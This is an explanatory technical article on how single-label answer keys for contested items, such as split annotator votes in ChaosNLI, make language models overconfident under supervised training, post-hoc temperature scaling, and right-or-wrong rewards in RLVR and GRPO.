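# Overconfidence from training language models on contested questions with a single answer key

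## What does it mean to be calibrated when people disagree about the answer?

A language model is overconfident when its confidence in its answers exceeds the rate at which they prove right. Developers train language models partly on questions paired with single answers. This is harmless for arithmetic and many questions of fact, because competent people all give the same answer. But competent people disagree about other questions, such as whether a comment is toxic or what a loosely worded sentence implies, and training data usually holds a single answer to these too. A model can learn to predict that answer almost without error, so its high confidence is accurate as a forecast of what the data contains. That confidence does not measure whether the question is settled, though readers can easily mistake one percentage for a measure of both.

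A *contested item* is a question or example on which competent people give different answers for reasons other than carelessness. The *answer key* is the one answer marked correct in the data, and training scores the model against it.

### How a split vote becomes one answer

Answer keys often come from annotators, people paid to label examples. In natural language inference, the annotator reads a context and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One context in SNLI, a widely used collection of such pairs, describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the paired statement is that the person is "falling to safety". Of the five original annotators, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. Entailment became the key, and researchers score models against it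 without counting the two neutral votes. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) gave the same pair to 100 new annotators in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, and the annotators split 50 to 50.

The pair belongs to ChaosNLI, a dataset for which Nie and colleagues gathered 100 annotations for each of 4,645 examples. From SNLI and a similar collection, MNLI, they chose only items on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the recorded label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These items had the closest original votes, and the changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets the items came from.

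Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. Annotators had to pass an entry test, and about one item in ten was a hidden check whose answer nearly everyone agrees on. Nie and colleagues also gave a sample of the items to a separate group of 100 people. On a scale from 0 (identical splits) to 1 (the maximum distance), the two groups' splits were 0.06 apart on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. A guess that gives every label an equal share was 0.38 and 0.30 away from the annotators' split. The split is therefore a stable property of the item, at least for annotators recruited this way.

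Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term *human label variation* for plausible variation in annotation. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold, and sometimes several labels are correct. The variation can also come from ambiguous wording, an unsure annotator or a real difference of opinion. The term excludes errors such as attention slips, though these are hard to separate from plausible variation in practice.

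There are two common ways to reduce the votes to a key. A *majority key* is the most common answer among several annotators, and a *sampled key* is the answer of one annotator chosen at random. The third source of ChaosNLI, a set of short stories called αNLI, came with one annotation per item, which works much like a sampled key. In one story, Sadie sets out on a huge hike and reaches the peak, and the annotator picks the more likely link between the two events. The key is that Sadie wanted to go to the top, but 58 of the 100 later annotators preferred the other option, that she almost gave up midway.

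In a simplified item that stands in for all of these, 60% of potential annotators answer A and 40% answer B, so the majority key is A. The *annotator distribution*, the share of annotators who give each answer, is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A small panel may not produce the key A, since five people drawn at random from this population would return a majority for B about 32% of the time.

### Calibration and honest reports

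A forecaster is *calibrated* when confidence agrees with frequency, so that claims made at 70% hold 70% of the time. The usual measure of the shortfall is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers group predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

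Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. If a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, its ECE is 0.15.

A low ECE is a modest achievement. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has an ECE of zero and tells nobody when to carry an umbrella. *Proper scoring rules* ask for more. Such a rule assigns a penalty to each reported probability once the outcome is in, and it is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when the outcome follows Q. The rule is strictly proper if equality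 holds only when P equals Q. Two strictly proper rules matter most for language models:

- The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.
- The *logarithmic score* is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

Now take the 60/40 item, draw one annotator at random, and let that person's answer be the outcome. A model reports probability p for A. Its expected Brier score is

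0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = 0.24 + (p − 0.6)²

which is smallest at p = 0.6. The logarithmic score has the same optimum, and under it a report of 100% carries an infinite expected penalty, because B does sometimes occur. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, use the same numbers to show what accuracy misses. Two forecasters face an event with a true probability of 0.6. One reports 0.6 and the other reports 1. Both predict that the event will happen, so both are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

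If the majority key is used as the outcome instead, the outcome is always A, so the penalty is (1 − p)² and the best report is 1.

| Reported probability of A | Expected Brier score, random annotator as outcome | Brier score, majority key as outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The scoring rule is the same in both columns and works as intended in both. It rewards reporting an honest probability for whatever outcome it is given, and the people who built the answer key choose that outcome.

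### Three quantities behind one percentage

"60% confident in A" could mean the probability that A matches the key, the share of people who hold A, or the probability that A is true. On the running item, the share of people who hold A is 0.6, but the probability that A matches the majority key is 1. A model that gives A 100% confidence on every item of this kind is therefore perfectly calibrated to the majority key, with an ECE of zero, even though its output doesn't show that people disagree. If the key is instead the answer of a randomly drawn annotator, the probability that A matches it is 0.6, the same as the share of people who hold A.

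The probability that A is true depends on the annotators' reliability as well as their votes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats each annotator's label as an unreliable reading of one true label, takes the annotators' error rates as known or estimated, and corrects ECE for them. The probability that A is true can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose that A and B start out equally likely and that each annotator independently finds the truth 70% of the time. If A gets 60% of the votes, it is 70% likely to be true when the vote is three to two, but the odds in its favor are more than twenty million to one when the vote is sixty to forty.

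That calculation holds only if there is one true answer and the annotators' errors are independent. If the 40% share some piece of expertise, the larger group could be wrong. And in the parachute example, there is probably no hidden fact about "falling to safety" for the votes to reveal.

### Is calibration error still meaningful?

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that ECE is the wrong measure for contested items. They hold that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it outputs the exact annotator distribution for every item. The top answer of this classifier, which they call the oracle, always agrees with the majority key, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence on contested items is lower. On the 60/40 item, the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.4, and ECE counts all of it as error.

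The same thing happens on real data. Baan and colleagues compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained on SNLI, using the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. RoBERTa had the better ECE, 0.14 compared with the oracle's 0.25, even though it matched the majority on only 74% of items and its probabilities were on average 0.26 away from the annotators' shares. To reach an ECE of zero, the oracle would have to raise its confidence above the share of people who agree with it. This objection to measuring ECE against a majority key is hard to answer.

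In its place, Baan and colleagues propose measures that compare the model with the annotators item by item. The strictest is the total variation distance, which with two answers is the gap between the model's probability for A and the share of people who answer A. The oracle scores 0, while a model that is certain of A scores 0.4 on the running item. These measures need many annotators per item. On a 60/40 item, the share estimated from five annotators has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and 100 annotators bring it down to 5. Baan and colleagues also concede that a single distribution may hide subgroups, because 60/40 could describe one divided population or two groups that are each unanimous.

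Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, respond by keeping ECE but changing the outcome it compares confidence with. For each item they draw a label at random from the annotators' labels, compute ECE against the drawn labels, and average over 100 rounds. They call the result true-label ECE, a slightly unfortunate name because "true" here means drawn from the annotators, not factually correct. The oracle's answer now matches the drawn label about 60% of the time, in line with its 60% confidence, so its error disappears apart from sampling noise. The model that is certain of A has an error of 0.4. Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, can move the two versions of ECE in opposite directions.

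This answers the oracle objection, but it leaves an old weakness of ECE, which averages over items. Suppose half the items on a test are unanimous for A and half are split 60/40. A model that gives A 80% on every item matches a random annotator 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero, even though it does not distinguish disputed items from undisputed ones. The item-by-item distance shows the problem, since it is 0.2 on every item. So does the Brier score, which averages 0.16 for this model and 0.12 for the oracle. Tao and colleagues report proper scores alongside ECE, which seems safer for contested items.

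### Missing knowledge and real division

If a model gives answers A and B 50% each, this could mean that both answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, find both readings in the research literature, sometimes within a single explanation of calibration. They argue that one set of probabilities cannot represent both. They would use the probabilities for the spread of human answers and estimate the model's risk of error by other means.

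Statisticians call the two kinds of doubt *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when there is nothing more to learn about the source of the data. *JUCAL* (2026) states that knowing the exact probability of each label removes all epistemic uncertainty, even if several labels keep some probability. A model that has learned the 60/40 split exactly therefore has only aleatoric uncertainty. It has no more to learn about the annotators as a population, but it still cannot predict the next one's answer with certainty.

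The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. Some definitions put its epistemic uncertainty at the maximum because the two hypotheses disagree completely, while others put it near zero because only two remain. Kirchhof and colleagues add that conversation shifts the boundary, because a chatbot can ask what an unclear question means. Adding that the parachutist's plane was on fire would probably bring many of the annotators into agreement, but such a detail would not help settle a dispute that rests on values.

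Current methods for estimating a model's uncertainty work poorly for this second kind of doubt. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that methods that work well on unambiguous questions perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) traces part of the problem to models that settle on one arbitrary reading of an unclear question, so that repeated answers agree and the model looks certain.

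### Where the key enters training

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the recorded answer to a prompt more probable. The usual training loss is the logarithmic score with the key as the outcome, so the earlier arithmetic applies. Training on a majority key moves the model's probability for A towards 1, while training on a sampled key, over many similar items, moves it towards 0.6.

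In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and is rewarded based on an automatic check of the final answer. This is usually a *right-or-wrong reward*, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that RLVR's usual tasks have a single deterministic answer, unlike many annotation tasks.

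A common algorithm for RLVR is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a model produces A five times and B three times on the running item, the majority key gives each A an advantage of about +0.77 and each B about −1.29, the same as if every annotator had answered A.

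## How does supervised training on a single label produce overconfidence?

A network that chooses between answers first gives each one a raw score, or *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two answers, only the gap between the logits matters. If Δ is A's logit minus B's, the probability of A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

so a gap of 0.4 gives A about 60% and a gap of 2.2 gives it about 90%. Training adjusts the gap to reduce the *cross-entropy* loss, which extends the logarithmic score to targets that put weight on more than one answer:

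loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

Here t is the target's weight on A. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is p − t, so each training step changes the gap in proportion to t − p. The gap grows while p is below t and shrinks while p is above it.

### Three targets for the 60/40 item

With a majority key, t is 1 and the change is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.4 when the model gives A 60% and 0.01 when it gives A 99%. The steps shrink but always raise p, and no finite gap makes p exactly 100%, so confidence keeps rising for as long as training lasts. The 40% of annotators who answer B don't affect any step.

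Now suppose the data holds many items that look alike to the model and split 60/40, and that each carries the answer of one random annotator. For about six items in ten t is 1, and for the other four it is 0. The average change is proportional to

0.6(1 − p) + 0.4(0 − p) = 0.6 − p

which is zero at p = 0.6. A model that has already reached 90% gets a push of 0.1 upwards from each A and a push of 0.9 downwards from each B, so its confidence falls.

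If the target is the full annotator distribution, t is 0.6 for every item, so the change is always 0.6 − p, without the noise. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) write this loss as the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the annotators' split, which is 0.67 on the 60/40 item and which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from that split and is zero only when they match.

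Many real answer keys come from small panels, and these fall between the extremes. If a separate panel of five labels each of the similar items, training moves p towards 68%, the chance that a majority of such a panel favors A. With panels of 101, that chance is about 98%.

The model's best prediction also averages over items it cannot tell apart. If 80% of such items have the majority key A and the rest have B, the best prediction for each is 80% for A, even if annotators were unanimous on every item. Supervised training can therefore calibrate the model well to the key. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* measured confidence as the probability the model assigns to the word or symbol that states its decision. Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration by this measure, while RLVR left the models highly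 overconfident.

### Memorising sampled answers

The result for sampled keys holds only while the model treats similar items alike. On the first pass through the data, the model cannot predict individual labels, so its best forecast is 60% for A. But developers often train on the same data several times, and each item has the same label every time. A network with enough capacity to tell the items apart can then beat the average loss of 0.67 by giving 100% to A on items labeled A and 100% to B on the rest, and its training loss approaches zero.

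Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, analyse this end state for labels that contain errors. They assume that the training set contains every possible input once, each with one random label. Minimising the loss then means fitting each input separately, with complete confidence in whatever label it has. Since confidence is 100% everywhere, ECE equals one minus accuracy.

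On the 60/40 items, such a model agrees with a new random annotator 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so its ECE is 0.48. A model that is certain of the majority answer has an ECE of 0.4. Training on the sampled key can therefore produce worse calibration than training on the majority key, although ideally the sampled key would produce perfect calibration.

Real networks move towards this state gradually. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) followed an image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that people labelled, sometimes wrongly. The correct labels dominated the early updates because they outnumbered the wrong ones. Once the network had fitted them, the wrong labels dominated the updates and the network memorised those too. Feng and colleagues saw test accuracy rise and then collapse even when they gave the training procedure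 the exact label error rates so that it could correct for them.

Both studies treat minority labels as mistakes. B is a legitimate answer to the 60/40 item, but the arithmetic of memorising a label is the same. The assumption of full coverage is extreme, and one or two passes through the data should cause less overconfidence than dozens. If a dataset keeps several annotators' answers, developers can draw a new one for each item on every pass. The draws then average out to the item's recorded split, so the model has no single label to memorise.

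### Correcting confidence against the wrong labels

Developers often correct a network's confidence after training, and the choice of target matters in this step too. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the top answer stays the same. Developers choose T by minimising cross-entropy on held-out items, usually with a single label for each.

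Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which temperature scaling on majority-vote labels worsens calibration against individual annotators' labels. Points on a plane form three clusters. Annotators agree about the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2, so the majority vote there is always class 1. A small network trained on the votes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.25% against the voted labels. Temperature scaling with a fitted temperature of 0.62 made the network more confident and cut that error to 1.11%, but it raised ECE against the labels of randomly drawn annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%.

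Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, left errors of 9.70% and 9.65%, concentrated in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a model that is completely certain of the majority answer everywhere has an error of 10%. All three corrections therefore removed nearly every trace of the 30%.

Tao and colleagues explain the direction of this bias in a first proposition. It concerns disputed items on which the vote always matches the majority, a share q of annotators holds the majority answer, and the model already gives that answer a probability above q. On these items, cross-entropy against the vote keeps falling as T falls. Cross-entropy against the annotators' split is lowest where the probability is about q, which takes a higher T. The temperature fitted to votes is therefore lower than the temperature fitted to the split. For two answers, the same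 conclusion follows from one line of algebra:

loss against the split = loss against the vote + (1 − q)Δ / T

where Δ is now the logit gap in favor of the voted answer. The added term shrinks as T grows, so including it moves the best T upwards. This version requires only that the model favor the voted answer on the disputed items, whether or not it is already too confident.

T was below 1 in the artificial example, but the proposition does not imply that it always will be. Items that a model gets confidently wrong push T up, and on real data they can outweigh the disputed items. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, fitting T to the votes gave 2.03, while fitting it to the annotators' splits gave 3.18. Temperature scaling on the votes therefore lowered the network's confidence, but by less than scaling on the splits would have.

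A second proposition is that the error grows with disagreement among annotators. The error is the gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and the share of annotators who give that answer. This assumes that the majority's share falls as the entropy of the votes rises, and that confidence is about the same at every level of entropy. A model with 98% confidence on every item is then off by 0.02 when annotators are unanimous and by 0.38 when they split 60/40.

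The result depends mainly on the assumption about confidence. Violating it would strengthen the result only if confidence rose with disagreement, though Tao and colleagues remark that a violation could only strengthen it. A model whose confidence fell to 62% on the 60/40 item would be off by just 0.02 there too. In practice, the networks adapted much less well. After temperature scaling on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, the average gap rose from about 2% on nearly unanimous images to about 18% on the most disputed ones.

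### How large is the effect?

Tao and colleagues compared corrections on four datasets, with two networks for each. CIFAR-10H and the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI have votes from real people, while the other two datasets have skin-lesion images with synthetic votes. For ISIC 2019, Tao and colleagues drew nine votes per image from a table of how often dermatologists confuse each pair of diagnoses, and for DermaMNIST they generated five per image in a similar way. The vote probabilities depended only on the consensus diagnosis, so an obvious melanoma was as likely to be disputed as a borderline one. These two datasets show how the corrections behave under simulated disagreement, but the error levels may not carry over to votes from real doctors.

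The figures below are ECE against random annotators, in percent. Dirichlet calibration is a more flexible correction than temperature scaling.

| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature, votes | Temperature, one random annotation | Temperature, full distribution | Dirichlet, votes | Dirichlet, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 4.46 | 1.25 |
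| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99 | 4.48 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 4.70 | 0.72 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79 | 10.55 | 2.82 | 3.22 | 11.55 | 2.57 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97 | 11.63 | 3.20 | 3.45 | 12.69 | 3.19 |
| ISIC 2019 (synthetic), EfficientNet-B4 | 25.87 | 18.72 | 10.09 | 9.76 | 20.03 | 8.35 |
| ISIC 2019 (synthetic), ViT-S/16 | 21.28 | 17.04 | 7.47 | 7.10 | 18.51 | 6.32 |
| DermaMNIST (synthetic), ResNet-18 | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.07 | 5.13 | 23.02 | 3.94 |
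| DermaMNIST (synthetic), ViT-S/16 | 37.55 | 24.65 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 24.55 | 3.18 |

Temperature scaling fitted to votes reduced the error in all eight cases, unlike in the three-cluster example, where it did harm, but it left a lot of error behind. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, fitting to votes lowered ECE from about 28% to 11%, while fitting to the full distribution lowered it to 3%. Most of that network's overconfidence was therefore the ordinary kind, which even single labels can expose, and roughly seven points came from using votes as the target. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, most of the removable error came from using votes.

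In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested other networks on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. The temperature fitted to single labels was too low in all nine configurations, and the better temperature was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high. Using the single-label temperature worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.079 on the language data but only 0.003 on the photographs, where annotators disagree less. Part of this difference may come from the fitting method rather than the labels, because Dogah fitted one temperature with the logarithmic score and the other with the Brier score.

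Dogah also reports that the harm grows with model size, but the evidence for language models is limited. The harm rose slightly with size on the SNLI items, where the largest model was also the least accurate, and fell with size on the MNLI items. The largest language model had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### One random annotation per item

The remedy in the table that needs the fewest annotations performs about as well as temperature scaling fitted to the full distribution of annotations. Tao and colleagues drew one annotation at random for each held-out item and fitted T to those. The resulting ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the full-distribution result in all eight cases. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 items were enough to bring the error below 2%. More data did not help the version fitted to votes, because its error comes from using votes as the target.

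This is the effect of a sampled key without memorisation, because T is a single number and cannot store the labels of hundreds of items. The random answers can therefore affect T only through their average. The annotator has to be chosen at random, because always recording the most senior annotator's answer would bring back a systematic target. The finding also does not extend to retraining a whole network. Kohli found that models fine-tuned on ChaosNLI needed roughly 20 to 50 annotators per item before their uncertainty reliably tracked which items divide people.

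When a dataset records only the voted answer for each example, Tao and colleagues soften these labels according to the model's average confidence in them. If the model gives the voted answers 80% on average, the method spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the answers. This cut ECE by between 9% and 77% relative to ordinary temperature scaling. But the voted answers don't record how people disagreed, so the method depends on the model's uncertainty resembling human disagreement. On ISIC 2019 with ViT-S/16, the two did not match, and ECE fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%.

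A single temperature also cannot identify the disputed items, because it raises or lowers confidence on all items together. This lowers ECE a good deal but the Brier score much less. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, the Brier score was 0.537 with the temperature fitted to votes and 0.520 with the one fitted to the full distribution. *Isotonic regression* is a more flexible correction that can apply any rising curve to the confidence scores. When Tao and colleagues fitted it to annotators' shares for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, it had the lowest ECE of all, at 0.72%, but its Brier score of 0.115 was worse than the 0.112 of temperature scaling on votes.

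Calibrating a model to random annotators' answers makes it less calibrated to the majority vote, because one probability cannot match both the vote and the split behind it. Tao and colleagues suggest that developers who need calibration to the vote could apply the paper's correction first and ordinary temperature scaling afterwards. If the correction uses a single temperature, the second step undoes it. Dividing the logits twice is the same as dividing them once by the product, so the second fit returns to the temperature that suits the vote. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers, has a related problem, because sets calibrated on majority votes leave out a random annotator's answer too often.

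### Why a more flexible correction can do worse

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. Dirichlet calibration lets every answer's logit affect every other answer's, which takes 110 numbers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10H. When fitted to votes, Dirichlet calibration had a higher ECE against random annotators than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. In the eighth, DermaMNIST with ViT-S/16, its ECE was 0.1 points lower. A method that computes a separate temperature for each item did worse than the single temperature in all eight cases.

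The likely reason is that a single temperature adjusts confidence on all items together. Making the model certain on disputed items would also make it more certain on its mistakes, and scoring against the votes penalises that heavily. A flexible correction can raise confidence on disputed items without raising it on mistakes. It does so wherever the vote is predictable, even if the vote hides a split, so it fits the wrong target more closely.

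Overfitting by the larger method could explain differences this small. But when Tao and colleagues fitted Dirichlet calibration to the full distribution, it beat temperature scaling fitted to the same target in all eight cases, so its flexibility helped once the target was right. Dogah found a similar pattern with isotonic regression. On language data, fitting it to single labels did at least as much harm as it did for temperature scaling in every configuration. For BERT-large on the MNLI items, it worsened the Brier score by 0.101, compared with 0.074 for temperature scaling.

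### Ratings reduced to one number

Many datasets about subjective qualities use *Likert scales*, on which each annotator rates an item from, for example, 0 to 4. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) gives the example of five annotators who rate an item 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The distribution of those ratings is 20% for 0, 60% for 1 and 20% for 2. Developers more often average the ratings, which gives 1, or turn them into a yes or no. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 also average 1, although one annotator chose the top of the scale. If any rating above 0 counts as a yes, the majority key is yes for the first item and no for the second, and neither key shows how far apart the annotators were.

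Ordinary cross-entropy is a poor fit for such scales because it ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone rates an item 1, putting the remaining probability on 4 gives the same loss as putting it on 2. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* therefore replaces the scale with a series of yes-or-no questions: whether the rating exceeds 0, whether it exceeds 1, and so on. For the first item above, the targets are 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%.

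*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that collapsing ratings in these ways itself causes miscalibration. Tao and colleagues corrected networks after training, whereas this study trained them on the distribution of ratings. Across several subjective prediction tasks, these models were better calibrated and closer to the spread of human judgments than models trained on collapsed ratings, and they predicted about as well or better. They also needed much less correction after training. This supports the view that the target matters during training too, though some of the benefit could come from less overfitting. Singh and colleagues found that networks trained on majority keys began to overfit sooner than networks trained on distributions.

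## How does a right-or-wrong reward remove uncertainty and hedging?

Supervised training compares the model's probabilities with a recorded target, so the model can learn how annotators split if the target includes that split. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward only raises the average reward, without comparing the model's probabilities with a target. It therefore pushes the model towards a single answer even when the answer keys are sampled in proportion to the annotators' answers.

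### Why mixed answers earn less

Let p be the probability that the model answers A on the 60/40 item, and let a randomly chosen annotator supply the key each time. The model earns 1 when both answer A or both answer B, so

expected reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This increases linearly with p, so it is highest when p is 1. Always answering A gives an expected reward of 0.60, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives 0.52. With a majority key, the expected reward is p, which rises faster but is also highest when p is 1. The argument extends to any number of answers, because the expected reward is a weighted average of each answer's chance of matching the key, and an average can't exceed its largest value.

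When 60% of the sampled answer keys are A, supervised training on them moves a model that gives A a probability of 90% back towards 60%. Reinforcement learning raises that probability further, because the expected reward keeps increasing with the logit gap between A and the other answer. If p is the model's probability of A, the slope is 0.2p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1 but never turns negative.

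The reward also removes doubt about the key itself. If the key is A for 80% of the items that look alike to the model, supervised training teaches the model to give A a probability of 80%. Under a right-or-wrong reward, always answering A scores 0.80 on average, while answering A 80% of the time scores 0.68, so the model does best by always answering A. Its answer probabilities then reflect which answer gets the most reward and no longer estimate how often each answer matches the key.

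Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that one optimum has this form. Any mixture of responses that the check accepts earns just as much, so a model can earn the maximum reward while giving the answer A in a hundred different wordings. Answers can also tie, since every value of p earns 0.5 if the key is sampled and annotators split exactly 50/50, as they did on the parachute example.

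*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the training objective, which is to maximise expected return (the average reward). It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward. On the 60/40 item with sampled keys, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, so the model would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. With a majority key, B earns nothing, so the model would still always choose A.

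### One GRPO step on the 60/40 item

Take again the group of five A's and three B's with the key A. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives each A its advantage of +0.77 and each B its −1.29. Both kinds of answer push the logit gap in A's favor. Making an A more likely widens the gap in proportion to 1 − p, and making a B less likely widens it in proportion to p. For a plain gradient step, the average push from the eight answers is

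[5 × 0.77 × (1 − p) + 3 × 1.29 × p] / 8 ≈ 0.48

whatever the value of p, because 5 × 0.77 and 3 × 1.29 are equal apart from rounding.

If a random annotator had supplied the key B instead, each B would have an advantage of +1.29 and each A −0.77, and the push would be −0.48, towards B. Over many sampled keys, the average push for this group is 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.48, or about +0.10 towards A. Supervised training moves a confident model further when the key contradicts it than when the key agrees. GRPO moves the model equally far with either key for the same group of answers, so the average push is towards the more common key at every value of p.

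The push towards A weakens as the model's answers converge. In a group of eight answers with seven A's and one B, the B has an advantage of −2.65 and each A has only +0.38. If all eight are A's, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. A model that answers A 95% of the time produces a unanimous group about two times in three. A finite run may therefore end before the model reaches 100% A, but with a majority key no reward moves it back towards B.

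### A bias towards answers that are already likely

GRPO can also reduce variety among answers that earn the same reward. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a language model to write mathematical proofs, using about 9,600 theorems and Lean, a proof checker that accepts any valid proof. On 200 other theorems, the model proved more than it had before training when given 1 to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when given hundreds.

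To find out why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems and ranked the sampled proofs for each by their probability under the starting model. They then checked which correct proofs had become more likely after training. Correct proofs that were more likely at the start gained probability more often, and the rarest almost never gained. The same pattern appeared in a toy problem in which a small network chose among 128 actions. GRPO's formula doesn't favor likely answers, so He and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from the optimiser, which turns the formula into parameter changes.

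The paper's main remedy lowers the reward by up to a quarter for correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce. Together with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, this let the model prove more theorems when it had many attempts, but slightly fewer when it had one or two. Taking more optimisation steps on each batch of samples also helped, though it slowed training.

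On a contested item, this remedy would not preserve B, because an answer marked wrong still earns 0. It might preserve some wordings of A. If "A, though many people would say B" is a rare way of giving the keyed answer, GRPO could make it rarer and an unhedged "A" more common, even though both earn 1. This is a guess based on results from theorem proving, and He and colleagues did not test hedged answers.

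### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that they started with. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is curved, so the best point can now lie between 0 and 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative for each response to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The result is

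optimal probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With two answers, the odds of A are multiplied by exp((reward for A − reward for B) / β). A model that starts at 60/40 has odds of 1.5 for A. If the key is A and β is 0.5, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, so the odds rise to 11.1 and the probability of A to 92%. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 99.99%.

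A sampled key has a weaker effect than a majority key because the average rewards for A and B differ by only 0.2. It has the same effect as a majority key with a penalty five times as strong.

| β | Optimal probability of A, majority key | Optimal probability of A, sampled key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

He and colleagues used 0.02 in their default run and 0.10 in the runs with a stronger penalty. These values don't transfer exactly to the formula, because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. This magnifies the reward when most answers agree, which makes the outcome more extreme. For plain gradient steps with groups of eight, a majority key and a β of 0.5, the advantages and the penalty balance at about 99.7% for A, instead of the formula's 92%.

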